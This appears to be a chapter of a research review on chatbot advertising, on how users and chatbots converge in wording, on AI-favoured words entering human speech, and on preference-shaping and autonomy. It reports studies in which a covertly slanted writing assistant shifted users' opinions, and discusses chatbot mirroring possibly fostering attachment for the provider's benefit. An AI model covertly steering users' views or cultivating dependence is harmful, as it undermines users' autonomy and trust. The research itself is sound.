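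### Advertising in chatbots today

The advertising that chatbot companies publicly describe is more restrained than the persuasion in the book experiment. Qiu and Mei compared what the companies' own documents said in May 2026.

| Service | Where ads appear | How chats inform ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, with a label | The current chat, and possibly past chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, with a line linking the ad to the conversation | The whole current session |
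| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or sometimes within the AI summary | Google's existing ad systems choose the ads |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats disclosed | Chats may help to personalise ads across Meta's platforms |

The AI search service Perplexity showed users products they could buy but said advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads and sponsored answers. Some of this may already have changed. Qiu and Mei found no official account of paid advertising inside Google's Gemini app, but by September The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) named Gemini among the chatbots that advertising was moving into.

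OpenAI has had the fastest publicly visible expansion of chatbot advertising. When it began testing ads in the United States in February, it promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not influence answers. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

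OpenAI's FAQ page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company separates ads from answers. Ads run on different systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't alter or rank its replies. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, not conversations. Only adults on the Free and Go plans get ads, and none appear near conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health.

OpenAI chooses ads in ChatGPT based partly on the subject and purpose of the current chat, though advertisers don't see the chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model uses several messages to infer what the user wants and helps run the auction between advertisers. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. Turning personalisation off stops this, but the system still uses the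 current chat.

ChatGPT's ads most resemble the version of the book experiment that put sponsored titles first and described them neutrally. That version had little effect, so the 61% figure suggests what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the answers themselves, not what ChatGPT's ads do now. OpenAI has promised not to do this, but it is still revising its other advertising rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August.

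Less is known about dedicated companion apps. Several have carried ads, but an ad beside a chat is different from a paid recommendation made by a character. Qiu and Mei's comparison doesn't cover companion apps, and it is unclear whether any of them sells recommendations. Companion chats may be less useful to advertisers, because someone describing her day reveals less about what she is ready to buy than someone comparing running shoes.

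The overlap between companionship and advertising may matter more on general assistants, where most people who use AI for company seem to find it. Meta runs AI characters as well as an assistant, and if its policy on personalising ads covers both, what people tell a character could affect the ads they see on Instagram. People can also use ChatGPT as both a confidant and a shopping adviser. OpenAI says it won't show ads beside conversations about mental health, but its Q&A page doesn't make clear whether something a user says in one of those conversations could help select an ad later.

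## Do people adapt their language to a chatbot while talking to it?

People usually know when they are choosing a book, but they make far more choices about words in conversation and notice hardly any of them. Someone whose friend keeps calling the sofa a settee may be calling it a settee too by the end of the evening.

### Why speakers converge

People adjust how they talk to suit the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. When the adjustment makes two speakers more alike, it is called convergence. Adopting a partner's word for something, such as "settee", is called lexical entrainment. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how partners reach a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement about what to call a thing and how to view it.

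Researchers have two main explanations for why people adapt their language to a conversation partner. The social explanation is that people move towards the speech of those they want to be close to, and sometimes away from the speech of outsiders. The other is that hearing a word automatically makes it easier to produce a moment later, whoever said it. Either could apply to a chatbot, since people tend to treat computers politely and reading a word on a screen may be enough to prime it. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) try to tell the two explanations apart.

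People may also talk to a machine differently from the start. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer-service conversations in which people were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent with AI assistants than with human agents. The comparison covered only people's opening messages, so they weren't copying anything the assistant had written.

### Words supplied and words taken up

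Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an apology to her sister and sends it without editing it. The sister reads the chatbot's words, but the woman's own language may not have changed. She adopts one of those words only if she later uses it in a sentence of her own.

Text written by a chatbot can still misrepresent the person who sends it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write.

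Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

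Chat logs are better evidence of adoption, because people mostly type their own messages. But in the conversations Chen and colleagues analysed, some people pasted in long texts, which is partly why the average user message was 324 words long while the median was 18. Some of those texts may have come from an AI.

### Measuring convergence

A common measure asks whether a person is more likely to use a feature just after her partner has used it. The feature $t$ can be a particular word or a type of word, such as negations. If A is the chatbot and B the user,

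$$\text{Conv}(B \rightarrow A, t) = P(\text{B's reply has } t \mid \text{A's message had } t) - P(\text{B's reply has } t)$$

In a hypothetical case, a user sends 100 replies, and 20 of them contain the word "boundaries", an overall rate of 0.20. Forty of her replies directly follow a chatbot message containing the word, and 12 of those 40 contain it too, a rate of 0.30. Her convergence is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10. A score of zero would mean she was no more likely than usual to use the word after the chatbot did.

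The measure captures how she responds from one message to the next, but it can completely miss a lasting change in her vocabulary. If she came to like "boundaries" so much that she used it in every reply, both rates would be 1 and her score, the difference between them, would be zero.

Measuring convergence can also overstate the chatbot's influence. A user and a chatbot discussing computer files will both say "file", even if neither is influencing the other. If the user says "boundaries" first and the chatbot repeats it, her next use still counts as convergence on the chatbot. Conversations between people have the same problems, so it helps to compare them with chatbot conversations.

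### The chatbot does most of the adjusting

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied this measure to WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Blevins scored 100 common nouns in each language, as well as function words such as "the", "not" and "with", which people choose with little thought. For comparison, Blevins used two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats.

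| Who is replying (English) | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | .442 | .068 |
| A user to ChatGPT | .141 | .035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .132 | .036 |
| People asking for technical help | .104 | .022 |
| People giving technical help | .103 | .020 |

Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other. ChatGPT converged on its users far more, with a noun score three times theirs in English and three to four times in the other languages. The main exception to the human pattern was negations, on which users scored .081, while people talking to each other scored close to zero. Blevins suspects that this is related to ChatGPT's own very high score on negations, .213, in which case users may partly have been matching language that ChatGPT had picked up from them.

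Some of ChatGPT's lead could come from the length of its answers, since a long reply to a question about files is almost certain to include the word "file". The comparison with people also covers only English, and the everyday dialogues come from material for language learners. The chatbots were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

Other language models mirror too, not just ChatGPT. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), sixteen open models took over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. In 79% of the comparisons, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human they replaced. Models that had only learned to predict text generally mirrored more than models with further training as assistants. This kind of mirroring seems to come with learning to predict text, so a provider can get it without training a chatbot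 on users' approval.

If a user and a chatbot sound alike after an hour, it is probably mostly because the chatbot has adapted to the user. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, found that meaning converged about 77% of the time, while wording diverged about 57% of the time. It describes the accommodation as "AI-led", which means that the chatbot does more of the adapting, not that it sets the style.

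A user may carry changes in her language into the next day, but a chatbot without a memory feature loses its adjustments when the conversation ends. A single model also brings the same habits to millions of conversations with users who differ from one another. Small effects on each user could therefore add up to a visible change in how a population speaks, even though the chatbot adapts more than the user in each conversation.

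Mirroring could also influence people by making them feel close to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite research in which similar use of function words predicted whether two people would start a relationship. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, treats a chatbot's copying of the user's language as one possible mechanism. A companion that talks like its user might make her feel understood and want to spend more time with it, which would benefit the provider more than her picking up a word from the chatbot. This is an inference, because none of these conversation studies measured attachment.

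### Pronouns in longer chats

Blevins found no consistent tendency for users to converge more towards the chatbot's language as a conversation went on. Chen and colleagues found this tendency only for certain pronouns, in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o.

The researchers described each message by how often it used ten kinds of function word. They compared each user message with the chatbot message just before it, and with a random chatbot message from someone else's conversation. If users resemble their own chatbot more than a random one, something in the conversation has made their language more alike. By this measure too, the chatbot adapted more than users did, by a factor of 1.8. Its adaptation was strongest in its first reply, then fell and levelled off. Users adapted less at first and moved gradually closer over the first ten turns.

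Almost all of that gradual change was in "you", "I" and pronouns related to "I", as users moved towards GPT-4o's low use of "I" and moderate use of "you". Simple priming should also have affected articles and prepositions, so Chen and colleagues favour a social explanation, in which people are adjusting how they present themselves. They accept, though, that priming might work more strongly on socially important words.

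There is a more ordinary explanation for part of this change. People also say "I" less as phone calls between strangers go on, perhaps because they have finished introducing themselves. Both speakers on a call change together, but a chatbot's style stays the same, so a user who is only settling into the conversation will seem to be moving towards it. The effect was also small, and only 50.2% of conversations moved towards greater similarity.

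Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Blevins points out that someone who responds to her partner at a steady rate can still become more like that partner over time.

The drift was absent when people wanted help with code and strongest in a catch-all group of 626 conversations that included casual chat and role-play. Those are the closest this study comes to companionship, but the group also included translation and brainstorming, so the stronger drift can't be attributed to the companion-like conversations.

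### Picking up new words and grammar

One way to deal with echoes is to count only words that a person had not already used. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, did this with 78 university students learning German. Working alone, each student described pictures of a haunted house, which gave the researchers a baseline vocabulary. They also played spot-the-difference aloud, once with a classmate and once with an AI voice. A student's word counted as taken up if the partner had said it first and it was missing from the student's baseline.

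The AI introduced about 80 new words on average and the classmates about 36. Students adopted a smaller share of the AI's words than of their classmates' (9.3% against 16.2%), but the AI introduced so many that students often adopted more words from it overall. Among students playing their second game, those with the AI adopted 4.6 words and those with a classmate 2.6. The researchers found no clear difference between human and AI partners after adjusting for how much each side had said.

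Students were, however, more likely to reuse a grammatical pattern such as *mit dem Hund* ("with the dog") shortly after the AI had used it than after a classmate had, even when the researchers compared equal amounts of input. Classmates speak in fragments and restart their sentences, while the AI produced complete, regular phrases that are easier to copy.

Language learners have a good reason to copy a fluent speaker, so native speakers chatting casually may copy less. Scheinberg and colleagues also stress that they measured immediate reuse, not learning. Still, the vocabulary result suggests that people could pick up a lot from chatbots simply because chatbots produce so much language.

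### Failing to agree on a name

In two other experiments from 2026, people and models had trouble agreeing on what to call things. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners went through a set of ten abstract figures five times, taking turns describing a figure so that the other could pick it out. Pairs of people quickly settled on nicknames. Their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

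People paired with GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%. The model tended to describe shapes and angles where people saw an ice skater, and it often didn't use the names they proposed. People did adapt in one way, by writing longer messages to the model than to other people. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons, its messages became as short as a person's, but the pairs still made more mistakes and had fewer words in common than pairs of people did.

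Zeng and colleagues used pictures of baskets and let partners talk back and forth freely. Two people might settle on a name like "scary rodent" for one basket. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a human partner, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model kept using new words for baskets it had already described, and sometimes lost its place in the sequence. Some people tried asking it questions and then gave up.

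It may seem strange that models which mirror so strongly should fail at this. But repeating words from the last message is easier than settling on a short name and keeping it because it worked. In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the words GPT-5 used for a figure depended little on whether its human partner had understood the previous description. (The two studies disagree about pairs of models, which reached 99% accuracy with the figures but got worse with the baskets.)

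Adaptation also depends on what people think they are talking to. *Human Alignment* used a game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. People adapted differently to a language model than to a person, and their beliefs about their partner also affected how they adapted.

Friends and couples often have private names for things, and these results suggest that people may create fewer of them with a chatbot. But neither game is much like a nightly chat, where most things already have names. Later models may also do better.

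### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A person who adopts a chatbot's phrases might also adopt its opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using an assistant that finishes people's sentences. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set up to argue either yes or no.

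In any given sentence, people with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side. The assistant supplied much of this text. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and about 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% whole.

The attitude survey afterwards is better evidence of the views people adopted. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, against 35% of the unaided group. The assistants moved the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by about 0.2. The two scales differ, but the gap suggests people wrote a good deal they didn't come to believe.

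Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those it agreed with said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. New arguments probably don't explain the whole effect, since people's posts leaned the assistant's way from the first sentence instead of shifting as the arguments accumulated. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that she believes it.

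Opinions shifted much more in the writing experiment than they did after eight weeks of covert argument in the basic income experiment. But its participants all had to address the topic, few of them had entrenched views on it, and they answered the survey in the same session. The researchers had also made the slant as strong as they could.

Newer work examines how this happens and whether it requires a deliberate slant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studied single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may have more influence on what people express. *Reactive Writers* (2026) returns to the question of social media and examines how writers encounter, judge and incorporate each suggestion as it appears. It points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to pick some framings and examples over others. The essays on money and happiness fit this point,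 because they drifted towards neutrality although the researchers hadn't asked for it. However, Abdulhai and colleagues' figure describes what people wrote, not what they believed.

Companion users do some of this co-writing too. In role-play, the user and the chatbot take turns writing a story, and a user may ask her companion how to word a difficult message to someone else. A slanted suggestion could influence her more than a slanted remark in a chat, because she would be putting it in her own voice.

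### After the conversation ends

None of these studies shows that the changes in words, pronouns or opinions lasted. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions during the session, Scheinberg and colleagues counted reuse within a visit of about 90 minutes, and Chen and colleagues say whether the changes persist is an open question.

An AI can continue to influence people after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified medical-style images with help from a biased AI went on making its errors without it. But those people were learning an unfamiliar task from what looked like an expert, whereas adults who have spoken their own language for decades have much firmer habits.

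Research on conversation between people gives reason to expect little spillover. Chen and colleagues describe classic experiments in which partners agreed on what to call things and kept using those terms throughout a conversation, but didn't carry them over to new partners. If that pattern holds, the woman who says "settee" to her friend will still say "sofa" to her husband.

Companion users could differ because they return to the same partner repeatedly, so language habits could build up within that relationship even if they never spread to anyone else. Accommodation theory also predicts that people converge more on a partner they want to be close to, so a user who loves her companion might copy it more than a programmer copies a coding assistant. But a companion that closely mirrors her style leaves her less to copy. The WildChat studies can't settle this, since they cover ChatGPT and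 treat each conversation separately. Testing whether habits carry over between companions and friends would require months of the same people's messages to both.

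## Are people speaking more like AI when no AI is present?

Someone who picks up a word from a chatbot might also start using it at dinner with her family. About a year after ChatGPT came out, Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, noticed that he was saying "delve" more often, he told Scientific American. He and his colleagues set out to see whether the same was true of other people.

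"Delve" is an AI-favoured word, meaning that chatbots use it much more often than people used to. Any recent writing may have been produced by a chatbot, so unscripted speech is better evidence of people's own language. The research so far concerns general chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, not companion AI.

### Finding the words ChatGPT overuses

Yakura's team took texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, such as scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and had its models edit them. The instructions were simple, for example "Please polish this text". The researchers then compared how many documents contained each word before and after editing. If $p$ is the share of documents that contain a word, its score is

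$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{edited}}}{1-p_{\text{edited}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}}{1-p_{\text{original}}}$$

A positive score means editing made the word more common. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, editing multiplied its odds by 11 and its score is about 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 50. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored high. The main analysis used scores from scientific abstracts and focused on the top 1% of words.

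For speech, the team first collected 771,591 podcast episodes, then built a larger set of 824,634. They also analysed 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions. Academics often read their talks from a script, which ChatGPT may have edited, so the podcasts are better evidence.

To screen out scripted podcasts, the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech, using human ratings based on signs such as "um", repetitions and corrections. The program was right about 90% of the time. Another program checked that each word had the intended meaning, so that a mention of Taylor Swift did not count as "swift".

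### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

If people say "delve" more in 2024 than in 2021, its use may already have been rising every year. Yakura's team therefore used a synthetic control, which combines unaffected cases, in this study other words, into a weighted mix to estimate what would have happened without an event.

Suppose that in the six years before ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve" closely followed a weighted average of the use of three other words, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. After the release, the same average gives an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. If the estimate a year later is 2% of episodes and "delve" actually appears in 3%, its use is 50% above the estimate.

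The method depends on choosing comparison words that ChatGPT has not affected. If people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", the use of "explore" would fall, and comparing the two would exaggerate the rise in "delve". The researchers excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each AI-favoured word, and any that ChatGPT strongly favoured or avoided. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose earlier use had changed most like that of the AI-favoured word, and weighted them to match it as closely as possible.

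They then tested whether the gap between a word's actual and estimated use began to grow after the release:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{post}}\,d_t\,(t-T) + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the gap in month $t$, measured as a difference in base-10 logarithms, and $T$ is the release date. Time is in years. The switch $d_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, $\alpha$ is the starting level, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. $\beta_{\text{post}}$, the effect of interest, is the change in the gap's yearly growth after the release.

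Raising 10 to the power of $\beta_{\text{post}}$ gives a yearly growth factor. If the gap was flat before the release and $\beta_{\text{post}}$ is 0.176, then $10^{0.176}$ is 1.5, and the word's use grows 50% a year relative to its estimate. After the 18 months of the main analysis, its use would be 84% above the estimate. Most words changed far less. Across 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, the median change in slope, up or down, was 0.015, or about 3.5% a year.

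### Which words rose?

People's use of several words that AI favours, including "delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Their use of words that ChatGPT avoids did not fall correspondingly. People seem to have added to their vocabulary without giving up many of the words they already used.

The rise was earliest and strongest in science and technology podcasts. Yakura's team also saw signs of it in education, business and a general sample of podcasts. They included sport as a more distant comparison, and do not list it among the topics where the rise seems to be spreading. This fits the idea that people who read or use more AI-written text change first, though people discussing sport also have less occasion to use words like "delve".

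Many other words also changed in frequency. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" fell steeply as COVID receded, while "gpu" and "python" rose with interest in computing. The researchers therefore chose words based on how ChatGPT edits text rather than on which words had risen most.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), had more mixed results. It compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025, about 22.1 million words in total. The study looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI and found 20. Those 20 words became about 23% more common on a weighted average. Their synonyms became about 3% more common, which could easily be chance.

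| Word | Uses per million words, before | After | Clearer than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | Yes |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | Yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | No |
| pivotal | 2.7 | 2.7 | No |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | Yes, a fall |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | Yes, a fall |

Six of the 20 words became less common. The most famous of the 20, "delve", became more common, but people said it only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 in the later ones, too few to rule out chance. Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values.

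The mix of speakers changed as well. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast for the two periods, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer. His show supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones, so the habits of one host and his guests could explain some of the differences.

### News in 34 languages

The same kind of change appears in writing in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists' originals. Across 100,000 English sentences, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's endings and 16 times in the journalists'.

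For each language, Juzek took the 20 words that the model overused most and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Use of the overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

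The falls are also a reason to be cautious about the rises. The news collection draws on a changing mix of websites and doesn't record which site each sentence came from. AI-favoured words could become more or less common in a language's sample because the sources changed, even if every journalist wrote as before.

Some journalists may also have used a chatbot to write or edit their articles, so the news study can't establish that people have adopted the words themselves. It mainly shows that AI-favoured vocabulary is becoming more common in many languages, and that the overused words often have similar meanings. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

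### Did ChatGPT cause the change in speech?

Yakura's team concludes that ChatGPT's release caused the rise in AI-favoured words on podcasts. They have a good case, but several other explanations are possible.

Some of the speech may have been scripted. The researchers judged how spontaneous each episode was from a stretch in the middle, so they could have missed a scripted introduction or advertisement. A host reading an advertisement that ChatGPT helped to write might say that a mattress "boasts" some feature, even if she never uses that word in her own unscripted speech. Anderson and colleagues couldn't remove all the advertisements or prepared questions either, though they think these made up only a small part of each episode.

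Many of the words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. Matching each word to others with a similar six-year history accounts for steady growth, but not for a word whose use was about to rise sharply anyway. To check for this, Yakura's team repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. None of those dates produced as large an average acceleration in the most AI-favoured words. One word's use could have sped up in late 2022 by coincidence, but this is less likely for a whole group of words whose only obvious connection is that ChatGPT overuses them.

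The comparison words are a less serious weakness. The researchers admit that ChatGPT may have affected some of them too. But the overall pattern held when they used only ten comparison words for each AI-favoured word, when they weighted the comparison words differently, and when they dropped the filters on meaning and ChatGPT's preferences.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows which speakers had used ChatGPT, or how much. A podcast guest may say "delve" because she talks to a chatbot every day, because she reads papers that a chatbot has edited, or because her colleague says it. All three could be effects of ChatGPT's release, so they don't undermine the claim about speech as a whole. But only in the first case would talking with a chatbot have changed how she speaks. Anderson and colleagues say that settling this would mean following speakers over time and recording their exposure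 to AI and the words they use.

### Mugs and cups

Yakura's team tested the direct route by having 496 people each play a picture game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the person picked it out and then described it aloud. The researchers had told the chatbot which word to use from each of nine pairs of synonyms, so it always said "mug" to some people, for instance, and "cup" to others.

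After 12 rounds, participants spent three minutes on number and shape puzzles, then described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. Their use of the chatbot's words was 36 percentage points higher than for word pairs the chatbot hadn't used with them. Only 3% had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary, which matters on some accounts of autonomy.

Because the researchers assigned the words at random, existing habits can't explain the result. Unlike speakers in the classic naming experiments, these people kept using the words with a new, imagined partner, at least for a few minutes. But they were still playing much the same game, which may have reminded them of the words, and they had already practised describing such pictures aloud. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" is also a smaller change than starting to say "delve".

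At the end, participants saw pictures with both words beside them and chose the word they preferred. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Without any influence from the chatbot, the figure should have been about 50%, since it used each word with about half the people. This 13-point shift is much smaller than the 36-point shift in free speech. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the chatbot mainly made its words come to mind more easily and had less effect on which words people preferred.

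### When the words became a giveaway

The use of "delve" on podcasts rose, then dropped sharply once newspapers and social media began discussing the word as a sign of AI. It ended up lower than before ChatGPT.

Scientific writing followed a similar course. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers and found that words like "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that such words spiked around 2024 and then declined in papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers.

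One reason is that the models changed. When Yakura's team had successive models edit scientific abstracts, "delve" gradually lost its advantage.

| Model | Odds of "delve" in edited abstracts, compared with the originals |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 380 times as high |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 100 times |
| GPT-4o | About 40 times |
| GPT-5 | About 0.7 times |

A change in the models could explain most of the fall in "delve" in papers, since chatbots may have written parts of them. It would explain less of the fall in speech. If people were only hearing the word less, they might return to saying it about as often as they did before ChatGPT. They now say it less often than that, so some of them are probably avoiding it because they don't want to sound like a chatbot.

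People can only avoid the words they recognise as signs of AI, though. Among 14,484 words in papers, Bekkerman and colleagues found 71 that rose and then dropped, and 796 that surged after 2022 without dropping. The 796 include "establish" and "emerge", which few readers would take as signs of AI. Another 199 words declined, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". Yakura's team did not find a similar decline in speech. This difference makes sense if chatbots are replacing words directly in papers, while people are only picking up some extra words when they speak.

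### Why do chatbots overuse these words?

The overuse probably comes at least partly from training on human ratings. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of one of Meta's small Llama models. One had learned only to predict text, and the other had also been trained further, including on human preferences. Both continued the same scientific abstracts from 2020.

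The further training made the model use certain words far more often. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 28 were more common in the further-trained version's output. But Meta had also trained that version to follow instructions and behave safely, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

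To test whether raters prefer these words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two versions of the same abstract that were similar in length, but one contained more of the words that the training had boosted. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

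A preference that slight would be hard to notice in any one rater, but Juzek and Ward suggest that training on a very large number of ratings can turn it into a strong habit in the model. The researchers removed any abstract containing "delve" or 20 other well-known AI words because people had already begun to react against them, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about the most famous examples. When the version with more boosted words included "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because that word had begun to stand out too.

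It is also unclear why raters would like these words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the words were already becoming more common, so the preference may partly reflect younger people's taste. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also take formal words as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up research has not supported a popular theory that traces "delve" to the English that raters in Africa speak.

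If this explanation is right, a provider's choice of raters, and of the task it gives them, can affect how people talk on podcasts. The raters slightly favour some words, training amplifies that preference, and people then read the words often enough to start saying them. Each step has some evidence behind it, but nobody has traced a single word through all of them.

### Is everyone starting to sound the same?

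Many people use the same few chatbots, an arrangement that Yakura's team compares to early broadcasting. It is natural to worry that this will lead to homogenisation, in which people's language becomes more alike. In the team's computer simulation, a speaker who never gave up a word influenced a network much more when connected to many others, and the word even reached people who had no direct contact with the speaker. This shows how a popular chatbot could have a wide influence, but the simulation assumes that people copy one another and doesn't measure how much they really do.

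Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, add that chatbots learn mostly from text, which leaves out nearly all natural conversation. So if people do converge on a chatbot's style, it will be one that already differs from ordinary talk.

However, people can use a few words more often without their language becoming less varied. If a hundred people each add "meticulous" to their vocabulary, each vocabulary grows slightly, but they also have one more word in common. Measures of variety within each text could therefore rise while the texts become more alike.

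Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary became more varied across 14,262 CHI papers published since 1982, and that sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but shared phrasing had returned to its historical level by 2026. The prose also became harder to read, a trend that began before tools like ChatGPT were available and seems to have sped up since. Bekkerman and colleagues similarly found no clear break in the variety of words within papers after 2022.

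These results don't rule out homogenisation elsewhere. Scientists already write in a fairly standard style, so there may be less variety to lose than in family conversation or regional speech. Juzek thinks AI may push many languages towards the same ideas, such as innovation and importance, but stresses that this doesn't mean the languages are already becoming more similar overall.

Any effect on speech would also depend on whether people used the same chatbot. Juzek compared how strongly different models favoured or avoided each word. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 mini agreed closely with Claude Haiku (0.85) but much less with Gemini (0.46). If the market were split among several providers, people's speech might change in different ways.

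### Does a provider gain anything?

The overused words have no obvious benefit for providers and may be a slight nuisance, since customers who want help with their writing don't usually want it to sound like a chatbot's. OpenAI's newer models have largely stopped overusing these words, which we wouldn't expect if the company benefited from spreading them.

A provider might benefit indirectly as people get used to AI wording. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure makes AI-favoured wording easier to read and more acceptable. Text from a chatbot could then sound more normal, and people might be more willing to use it. But this would also help rivals with similar models, and none of these studies tested whether it happens.

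Anderson and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, which they call the "seep-in" effect. If people absorb words through repeated exposure, they might absorb a model's political or social leanings in the same way, which could benefit its provider. However, people often have more reason to resist a new opinion than a new word. The eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, for example, changed people's views very little. The speech studies show that a chatbot's speech habits can spread to people who aren't using it at the time, but they are weak evidence that its opinions spread too.

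Yakura's team built its main word list from edited scientific abstracts, so it would largely miss the distinctive ways companion AI talks. Someone who chats with a companion every night might pick up its pet names, its way of comforting people or its habit of asking how everyone feels. To detect this, researchers would need to build a new list from companion conversations, then look for those expressions in what users say to their friends.

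## When does shaping a preference violate a person's autonomy?

A woman may like an early night because of a strict mother, a doctor's warning or years of tired mornings, but the preference is still hers. Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that nobody is self-made, and that lifelong influences explain what each of us wants. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou go further in *The Intercepted Self*, arguing that preferences come out of relationships with parents, friends, partners and even technology, so there is no finished self before these influences.

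A companion AI therefore doesn't violate someone's autonomy merely by influencing her from outside. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own desires and reasons, but it is hard to say what makes a desire one's own if every desire has outside causes.

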